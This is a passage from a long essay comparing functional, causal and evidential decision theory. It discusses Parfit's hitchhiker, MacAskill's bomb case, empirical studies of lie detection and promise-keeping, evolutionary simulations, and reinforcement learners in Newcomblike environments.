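MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures of success. They sometimes ask how agents do on average when facing the same problem repeatedly, sometimes how much utility a theory tends to produce in practice, and sometimes how agents do in imagined situations that differ from their own. He thinks they most often ask which theory would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she used it to make decisions.

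That is a question about decision procedures, whereas he takes CDT and EDT to set a standard for acts. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better if she follows rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a person could do well by CDT's standard without ever consulting CDT. MacAskill adds that none of these theories would be the best procedure for a human being, because nobody could carry out their calculations from moment to moment.

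Greene proposes what he calls success-first decision theories. He starts from the aim of connecting rationality more closely to success, rather than from an account of expected utility. He defends an experimental approach to comparing theories, in which followers of different theories face the same range of situations and we see who does best. This prevents a theory from winning because of one convenient case, but someone still has to choose the situations.

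Daniel Hintze's dissertation *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014) compares theories over classes of problems. In one such comparison, a theory dominates a rival if its followers do at least as well in every problem in the class and better in at least one. This doesn't require us to decide how common or important each problem is. By this standard, FDT dominates both CDT and the simple version of EDT in a class that contains only Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. But if we add the mind reader who punishes followers of FDT, FDT no longer dominates either theory. The comparison therefore needs a rule about which problems belong in the class, just as fairness does.

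Schwarz suggests testing theories across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". We would put followers of each theory in town and let them choose whether to pay, and those who refused would finish 1,000 ahead. We wouldn't count refusers left in the desert, because they never faced the choice. Schwarz thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on this test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime might reasonably count the missed lifts too, but even she shouldn't give it FDT if it is going to live among people who punish FDT agents.

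Caspar Oesterheld, an AI researcher who works on decision theory, doubts that any neutral measure exists. To compare two theories for the same person, we have to ask how well she would have done if she had followed the other one. EDT, CDT and FDT differ over how to answer this question. For example, if we ask how a two-boxer would have done by taking one box, a causal theorist holds the contents of box B fixed, while an FDT theorist doesn't. A measure that allows only one of these answers already favours the theory that gives it.

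### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to avoid this problem by defining success separately from any of the theories. He considers a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps by teaching it in schools. His measure is

E(U(*d*))

the average utility that people would have if everyone followed decision theory *d*.

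Sjölander defines EDT and CDT to fit this setting. Under EDT, a person chooses the act with the highest average utility among the people who perform it. Under CDT, she chooses the act that would have the highest average utility if everyone had to perform it. He adds his own theory, personal decision theory (PDT), under which she chooses whatever would be best for her in particular.

He then assumes that everyone has correct beliefs about whatever her theory requires her to consider, and that the theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose. On these assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory, such as EDT, under which everyone performs the same act, and that PDT does at least as well as any theory at all.

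By the second assumption, the population's average utility depends only on what people do. If they must all do the same thing, they can't do better than the act with the best average effect, which is the act CDT recommends. If they may do different things, they can't do better than each performing the act that is best for her, which is what they do under PDT.

Suppose 70% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and the reverse is true for the other 30%. Under CDT everyone smokes, and average utility is 0.7. Under PDT only the first group smokes, and average utility is 1.

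PDT wins here because its followers know exactly what each act would bring them, while Sjölander's CDT agents consider only averages. PDT's followers must know this for their beliefs to be correct in his sense. Most causal theorists would let an agent use everything she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some of them may have had something like PDT in mind. So the proof shows that people do best when they know the effects of their acts and choose accordingly, which few philosophers would dispute.

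Newcomb's problem is more revealing because the second assumption fails there. A predictor may respond to the theory someone follows, for instance by watching her face or eye movements, so the theory can affect how much money she gets other than through her act. PDT is then no longer sure to be best. PDT and CDT agents take two boxes, while EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough.

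Let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. A population of CDT agents gains *x* from the extra box and loses *z* × Δ because the predictor fills fewer boxes. CDT therefore does better than EDT only if

Δ < *x*/*z*

With the usual sums, *x*/*z* is 0.001. If the predictor remains 99% accurate whichever theory people learn, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins by 979,000. If she relies on old church membership lists, as she might in Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians, teaching people a theory today won't change the lists, so Δ is 0 and CDT wins by 1,000. Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they lead everyone to the same act, so any other theory under which everyone takes one box does exactly as well as EDT.

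We can apply the same measure to the hitchhiker. If drivers detect travellers' own conclusions about what they will do, a policy-maker should teach a theory under which people pay, because the average traveller will get 989,010 instead of 10,000. If drivers go by accent, the teaching won't change who gets a lift, so she should teach people to refuse to pay. These results are useful because they replace part of an argument about rationality with a factual question about what predictors respond to.

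But the measure's result depends on when the policy-maker acts. Sjölander's acts before the predictions. If she could teach only travellers who were already in town, teaching them to refuse would be better by 1,000. A causal theorist can accept both results as advice about what to teach people and when.

The best theory to impose on everyone may also differ from the best one for a single person to follow. If selfish strangers play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, a policy-maker would want everyone to stay silent, though each could still shorten her own sentence by confessing. Sjölander's models leave out interactions like this, and he names them as a topic for future research.

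### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case in which following the better policy is fatal. The last person in the universe, a woman, must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if she expected the woman to take Right. If the woman takes Left with a bomb inside, she will slowly burn to death. The predictor is wrong in only one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The woman can see a bomb in Left, and the predictor has left a note explaining that she expected the woman to take Right.

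The predictor simulates the woman, and Dai asks in the discussion below MacAskill's essay what the simulated woman sees. If she sees Left empty, an updateless agent can easily avoid the bomb by taking Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The simulated woman then takes Left, so the predictor leaves the bomb out. The case threatens FDT only if the predictor forecasts how the woman would respond to *seeing* a bomb, so we should assume that the predictor does.

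Let *L* be the value the woman places on her life, in dollars. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she will face one only if the predictor makes a mistake, so her expected loss is *L*/10²⁴. If her policy is to take Right, she almost certainly loses $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy as long as

*L* < 100 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶

which is far more money than exists. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. People accept much larger risks of death than this whenever they drive across town to save $100. Yet now that she can see the bomb, taking Left will kill her and save her only $100.

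CDT and EDT agents take Right, and an FDT agent takes Left. MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. Some people object that nobody should be completely certain of these, but he thinks a similar principle would hold for someone who is nearly certain.

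The traveller violates the same principle when she pays the driver, so the bomb case is the original disagreement with higher stakes. In another version, from Bentham's Bulldog, a predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and wakes only those he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose waking up is worth 1,000,000 and losing a leg is worth -200,000.

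| Policy | Advantage beforehand | Cost of carrying it out after the observation | How often its followers face that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver in town | 979,010 | 1,000 | 99% of the time |
| Cut off the leg | 798,200 | 200,000 | 99.9% of the time |
| Take the box with the bomb | About 100 | 9,999,900 | Once in 10²⁴ times |

In each row, the policy is better before the observation, but the act it requires is worse afterwards. CDT and EDT agents refuse all three acts, while an FDT agent performs them if the predictors model her reasoning.

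Someone who wants to pay the driver but leave the bomb alone needs a principle that separates the two cases. Gauthier's revised test provides one for agents who have committed themselves. The traveller's commitment has saved her life, so she should keep it. The woman in front of the bomb would have lost only $100 without a commitment, so she should break hers. But a sleeper who had committed herself would have to cut off her leg, because she would be left with 800,000 when she could otherwise have expected only 1,000. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must look for a different principle or refuse to pay the driver as well.

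Demski objects to how MacAskill describes his case. He thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should also have in mind how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents over that whole process. On MacAskill's own figures, an agent prepared to take Left will almost never see a bomb. Schwarz's test supports the opposite conclusion because it considers only how agents do once they are facing a bomb.

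The two sides agree on the probabilities before the woman looks, on what will happen if she takes Left, and on which policy she should have bound herself to before the prediction, had she been able to. Their main disagreement is about whether the earlier calculation still gives her a reason to act once she has seen the bomb. FDT drops the priority that Greene says both CDT and EDT give to the time of decision.

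Most people feel strongly that she should take Right, but part of that feeling may come from doubting the story. One commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that she has probably been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose she starts with a small probability *u* that the predictor only guesses, putting a bomb in Left half the time. The policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about *u* × 0.5 × $10,000,000, which exceeds $100 if *u* is above 1 in 50,000. A real person would surely have at least that much doubt, so she should take Right even by FDT's standard. The case counts against FDT only if we can set such doubts aside completely, and it's hard to know how far to trust our reactions when we try.

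### Useful dispositions or commitments?

In the summer of 2026, the argument turned to what kind of theory FDT is. Bentham's Bulldog allows that something like FDT might describe the dispositions people would want to have, but denies that it describes rational choice. Supporters who appeal to FDT's better results assume that useful dispositions lead to rational acts, which their opponents deny. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if supporters only want to know how to program an AI, they shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory than philosophers do.

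MacAskill had already suggested keeping both kinds of assessment, much as Parfit did. Under his "global" version of CDT, we evaluate acts, characters and rules separately, each by its effects. But he doesn't like the phrase "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

One response, published in July 2026, accepted much of this and tried to keep FDT's advice by treating it as a theory of commitment. All sides agree that it is useful to bind oneself before a predictor looks. The response therefore proposes that everyone make a general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. A traveller who has made this commitment pays the driver while admitting that paying does nothing for her. She doesn't need to think that she is changing the past, or even that her act is rational in the usual sense.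 She pays out of a kind of loyalty to her past self. On this view, the technical work on FDT is an attempt to define what her commitment covers.

This makes paying the driver easier to understand, but CDT doesn't support such a broad commitment. Like the traveller who rewrites her decision rule at noon, a CDT agent has reason to bind herself only where doing so can still affect a prediction. The predictor in MacAskill's case is long dead, so committing now to take Left can't remove a bomb that is already there, and it could make the woman take the box that contains it. She would think she should commit anyway only if she already accepted updateless reasoning. The proposal's defender answers that hardly anyone has yet predicted us accurately enough for the difference to matter. That may be true in real life, but it doesn't give the woman a reason to take the box with the bomb.

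If the traveller can still refuse to pay when she reaches the cash machine, she has to decide whether to keep her commitment, and CDT and FDT differ on whether she should. It is a question for psychology whether people can bind themselves by resolve alone, without a bank or a change in what they care about.

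## How far real people and learning systems resemble the case

Paying is the better policy only if a payer's chance of a lift, multiplied by the value of the rescue minus the payment, exceeds a refuser's chance multiplied by the full value of the rescue. Psychologists have measured how well strangers detect lies and predict each other's choices, and their results give a rough idea of those chances with a real driver.

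### How well strangers detect lies

Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or equipment and decided in real time. In a typical study, 41 judges each heard 16 people speak for just under a minute, and usually half of the statements were lies.

On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with truths than with lies. In the 207 samples where the two can be separated, they believed 61.34% of true statements and recognised 47.55% of lies, so they believed 52.45% of lies.

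Suppose a driver believes travellers who would pay as often as these judges believed true statements, and travellers who would refuse as often as the judges believed lies. With the standard utilities, a policy of paying is worth 0.6134 × 999,000 = 612,787, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5245 × 1,000,000 = 524,500. Paying is better by about 88,000, though the driver is hardly more accurate than a coin toss, because it raises the traveller's chance of rescue by almost nine percentage points. That increase is worth 88,900, while the expected loss from paying is about 613.

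An edge this small isn't enough when the price is closer to the value of the lift. A refuser's chance of a lift is about 0.855 times a payer's (0.5245/0.6134), so paying is the better policy only if the price is below about 14.5% of what the lift is worth. Suppose a commuter would value a free lift at $20 and the driver asks for $5. A policy of paying is worth 0.6134 × $15 = $9.20, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5245 × $20 = $10.49.

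Yudkowsky's driver reads faces, which is a poor way to detect lies. Judges who saw a silent video were right about whether someone was lying 50.5% of the time, against 54.0% for those who could also hear the speaker. When the video showed only the face, they barely distinguished lies from truths. A desperate traveller may also look dishonest when she isn't. Judges believed 53.4% of statements by people who had a special reason to want to be believed, compared with 57.2% of statements by people who had none.

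More recent figures on lie detection vary. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, 394 participants each judged one statement. Those without autism believed 70% of truths and about 55% of lies. Autistic participants believed more lies (74%) than truths (68%), but with only about a hundred people in each condition, that reversal could easily be chance. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes a study in which an AI judge recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. A driver with those rates would leave behind four out of five honest travellers but an even larger share of liars, so paying would still be the better policy.

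### When the driver should ignore his impression

Few of the judges in Bond and DePaulo's lie-detection studies had any incentive to be right, whereas a driver loses time and fuel if he rescues someone who won't pay. The hitchhiker's apparent honesty is such a weak signal that the driver may do better to ignore it.

In studies with equal numbers of truths and lies, Bond and DePaulo found that a statement was true 54.12% of the time when judges called it true, and false 55.84% of the time when they called it a lie. Suppose a driver expects half of all travellers to pay him 1,000. A traveller who seems honest is then worth about 541 to him on average, and one who seems dishonest about 442. He should take everyone if the trip costs him less than 442 and nobody if it costs more than 541, so his impression of a traveller should affect his decision only when the cost is between those amounts.

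Outside that narrow range, her willingness to pay doesn't affect whether she gets the lift, so refusing is never worse. But she probably doesn't know his costs. If she thinks they are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, a payer has about a 50.3% chance of rescue and a refuser about 49.4%. Paying is still better, by roughly 8,350, because her life is worth much more to her than the fare. Refusing would be better if the price were above about 1.8% of the rescue's value.

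### Predicting what someone will do

The driver needs to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, and lie detection is an imperfect substitute because someone can promise sincerely and change her mind at the cash machine. In 1993 Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested prediction directly. Groups of three strangers talked for up to half an hour, knowing that each would then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. The players chose privately and predicted what their partners would do.

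They predicted cooperation 161 times and were right 130 times. They predicted defection 37 times and were right 21 times. Overall, they were right 76% of the time, only slightly above the 74% they would have scored by always predicting cooperation. But the hitchhiker's choice of policy depends on how differently they treated cooperators and defectors. They expected cooperation from 89% of cooperators and 60% of defectors, a much larger gap than in the lie-detection studies.

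| Judges | Trusted payers or honest speakers | Trusted refusers or liars | Highest price at which paying is the better policy (share of the rescue's value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Bond and DePaulo | 61% | 52% | 14.5% |
| Non-autistic participants in the later study | 70% | 55% | About 22% |
| Autistic participants in the later study | 68% | 74% | None |
| The suspicious AI judge | 19.5% | 14.2% | 27% |
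| Players after a conversation (1993) | 89% | 60% | 33% |

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies and reanalysed the data from all known replications. They confirmed that people who know the game is coming can predict each other's choices better than chance.

Being told about the game in advance seems to affect how well people predict each other's choices. Manson and colleagues (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had students chat in threes without telling them that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow. Afterwards the students predicted each other's choices no better than chance. Among people who watched the conversations on video, only those who also hadn't been told about the game came close to beating chance, and they were reliably accurate only about the opposite sex. Other researchers had proposed crossed arms, leaning back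 and touching the face or hands as signs of a defector, but these were no help.

Parfit's traveller is closer to the players who knew about the game in advance, because she and the driver discuss the payment before he decides. But the comparison probably overstates how well the driver can predict what she will do. Someone in a Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate because she expects her partner to, so if a friendly conversation leads players to predict cooperation, those predictions can help bring it about. The traveller has nothing more to gain from the driver once she reaches the cash machine.

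### Promises that nobody enforces

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested whether people keep such promises. One player, A, could stay out, leaving both players with $5, or trust another player, B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A nothing, or roll a die, which gave B $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had declined to roll or had rolled the losing number. The players were anonymous, so B had no reputation to protect.

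When nobody could send messages, 56% of As trusted their partner and 44% of Bs chose to roll. When Bs could first write to their partners, 74% of As trusted them and 67% of Bs rolled. Many Bs therefore gave up $4 to keep their word, and a fair number gave it up even when they could not send a message.

A selfish B had little reason to roll under any of the theories. She would have $5 without A's trust. With it, she gains another $5 if she rolls and another $9 if she does not. Being a roller is therefore the better policy only if As trust non-rollers less than five ninths as often as they trust rollers. As are unlikely to distinguish the two that well from anonymous written messages, since a dishonest B can write the same words as an honest one.

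Charness and Dufwenberg explained the results by guilt, meaning a dislike of letting others down. On this account, a promise raises A's expectations, and B keeps it because she would feel bad about disappointing them. The economist Christoph Vanberg pointed out that B might instead care about keeping her word. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) describes his experiment to separate these explanations. Pairs exchanged messages before learning who would decide whether to roll. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner, who didn't know about the switch and so expected as much as before. These deciders could read what someone else had promised their new partner.

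Of the deciders who had made a promise to their partner, 73% rolled, compared with 54% of those whose new partner had received a promise from someone else. Both groups believed their partners expected about the same, so a general dislike of disappointing people doesn't explain the gap. A narrower kind of guilt might, if people feel bad mainly about disappointing hopes they raised themselves.

The gap is also hard to explain with an updateless rule. Vanberg's recipients didn't choose whether to trust anyone, so a selfish decider couldn't gain anything from a reputation for rolling. An FDT agent who thought her partner reasoned as she did might still roll, because before learning her role she would have expected $10 if both partners would roll and $7 if neither would. But her new partner was as likely to reason like her as the old one, so this gives her no reason to treat them differently.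 Caring about one's own promises explains the difference more simply.

The experiments therefore support the explanation Perplexed gave on LessWrong, that people who pay have ordinary desires, more than Barta's explanation that they follow an unusual rule. But they don't show that everyone has these desires. More than a quarter of Vanberg's deciders broke a promise to the person they had made it to, even though the sums were small. A hitchhiker who had promised a driver $1,000 would face a much stronger temptation to break the promise.

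### An evolutionary contest

Computer simulations can test decision rules without guessing what people want. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, programmed agents play games for points. Each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die. High scorers are more likely to reproduce, and low scorers are more likely to die. Another 0.1% change type at random.

The first contest is a Prisoner's Dilemma among 10,000 agents. A third always cooperate, a third always defect (as CDT agents would) and a third follow FDT. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, she gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of her opponent's type that is correct 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8 points, against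 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and they go on to take over the population.

This result depends on how well agents recognise each other. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect, so they do no better than CDT agents. They start to do better when the signal is right about 65% of the time.

The second contest uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which the paper treats as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. With a large prize of 10,000, a small one of 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, FDT agents take over even if every agent starts with CDT. The simulation then draws the prizes and the accuracy at random, keeping the predictor better than chance. FDT quickly dominates in three of the first six runs.

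That is about what we should expect. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, taking one box is the better policy when

small prize / large prize < (2*p* − 1)/*p*

If we draw two prizes at random, call the larger one the large prize, and draw *p* uniformly between 0.5 and 1, the inequality holds about 61% of the time. In the remaining cases, FDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do, so neither type has an advantage.

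The model's design somewhat favours FDT. It assumes that signals are always honest, so no defector can evolve to look like a cooperator, although a convincing liar would have a large advantage in such a population. It also leaves out every other kind of agent who would pay the driver. An agent who took one box out of habit would do as well as an FDT agent whenever one-boxing is the better policy, and so would an updateless CDT agent. The contest can therefore show that certain behaviour succeeds, but not that FDT is the best explanation of it.

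The paper's third game handicaps CDT directly. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to two thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. The CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents hit the target of 21.05. But the CDT agents miss only because the program makes them ignore other CDT agents when they estimate the average. CDT doesn't require this, since an agent can predict what others like her will guess without thinking she controls their guesses. If the CDT agents predicted each other correctly, both groups would guess 20 and do equally well.

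Even a fairer contest would not settle the philosophical dispute. The simulation adds up points over every round, including those in which the predictor leaves the large box empty, and causal theorists already accept that one-boxers do better by that measure. Who wins depends on where the designer starts each round. If every round began in town, as in Schwarz's test, agents who refuse to pay would finish slightly ahead and slowly become more common.

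### Learners whose environment predicts them

Reinforcement learning offers another test, because the programs needn't start with any decision theory. They try different acts and come to favour those that have brought the most reward. Many are value-based, meaning they keep an estimate of how much reward each act brings in each situation.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied reinforcement learners in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as its acts. They proved that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one under which every act the learner takes looks best given that the environment has already responded to that policy. In some environments, such a learner cannot settle on the best available policy.

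Suppose a learning program faces Parfit's hitchhiker thousands of times, and the driver takes it to town with a probability equal to its current chance of paying. At first it pays on 90% of the occasions when it reaches town. It records a reward of 999,000 when it pays and 1,000,000 when it refuses, so it learns to refuse more often, and the driver then takes it less often. The journeys that end in the desert don't lower its estimate for refusing, because on those journeys it never gets to choose between paying and refusing. Eventually it almost always refuses, so the driver almost always leaves it stranded. A program that compared whole policies by their average reward over all journeys would learn to pay.

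In Newcomb's problem, whether a value-based learning program learns to take one box or two depends on what the predictor responds to. If she responds only to how often the program takes one box, two-boxing earns $1,000 more at any given rate of one-boxing, so the program learns to take both. If she foresees each choice with 99% accuracy, one-boxing earns an average of $990,000 and two-boxing earns $11,000, so the program learns to take one. The learning rule is the same in both cases, so the program's choice is evidence about how the predictor works, not about which choice is rational.

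*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 result as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies directly. Its agent uses infra-Bayesianism, an approach for situations where an agent has no good grounds for assigning exact probabilities. The agent considers a set of possible worlds and chooses the policy whose worst expected result across those worlds is best.

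In a test on Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held either $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking only the opaque box instead of both raises the chance of getting the $10 by 2α − 1 and costs $1. One-boxing is therefore better when 10 × (2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

The researchers told the agent the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its caution about worst cases also made no difference, because it faced none of the uncertainty that such caution is meant to handle. An ordinary agent with the same information would make the same choices if it ranked whole policies.

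The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in another experiment, though that one had no predictor. It chose between two levers. One gave a reward more often, but in dangerous worlds that lever sometimes brought a loss of 1,000. In one test, 99% of worlds were dangerous, but a standard Bayesian agent started out believing that only 1% were. The Bayesian agent typically fell about 610 short of the best possible policy, and the infra-Bayesian agent about 10 short. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, it fell 0.4 short and the infra-Bayesian agent about 40 short. Aryal and colleagues attribute this second result to the infra-Bayesian agent's caution.

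The same caution would help a traveller who can't estimate how well the driver reads people. If she knows only that his accuracy is between 50% and 99%, a policy of paying is worth at least 499,500, while a policy of refusing could be worth as little as 10,000. Paying is clearly better if she judges each policy by its worst case while still in the desert.

The hitchhiker would still have to follow that policy in town. The infra-Bayesian rule for handling new observations is meant to help by recording the value an agent would have received in the possibilities that an observation has ruled out. This keeps later choices consistent with the original plan, much as updateless choice does. So far the researchers have built only agents that make isolated choices, and they leave multi-step problems, such as reaching town and then deciding whether to pay, to future work.
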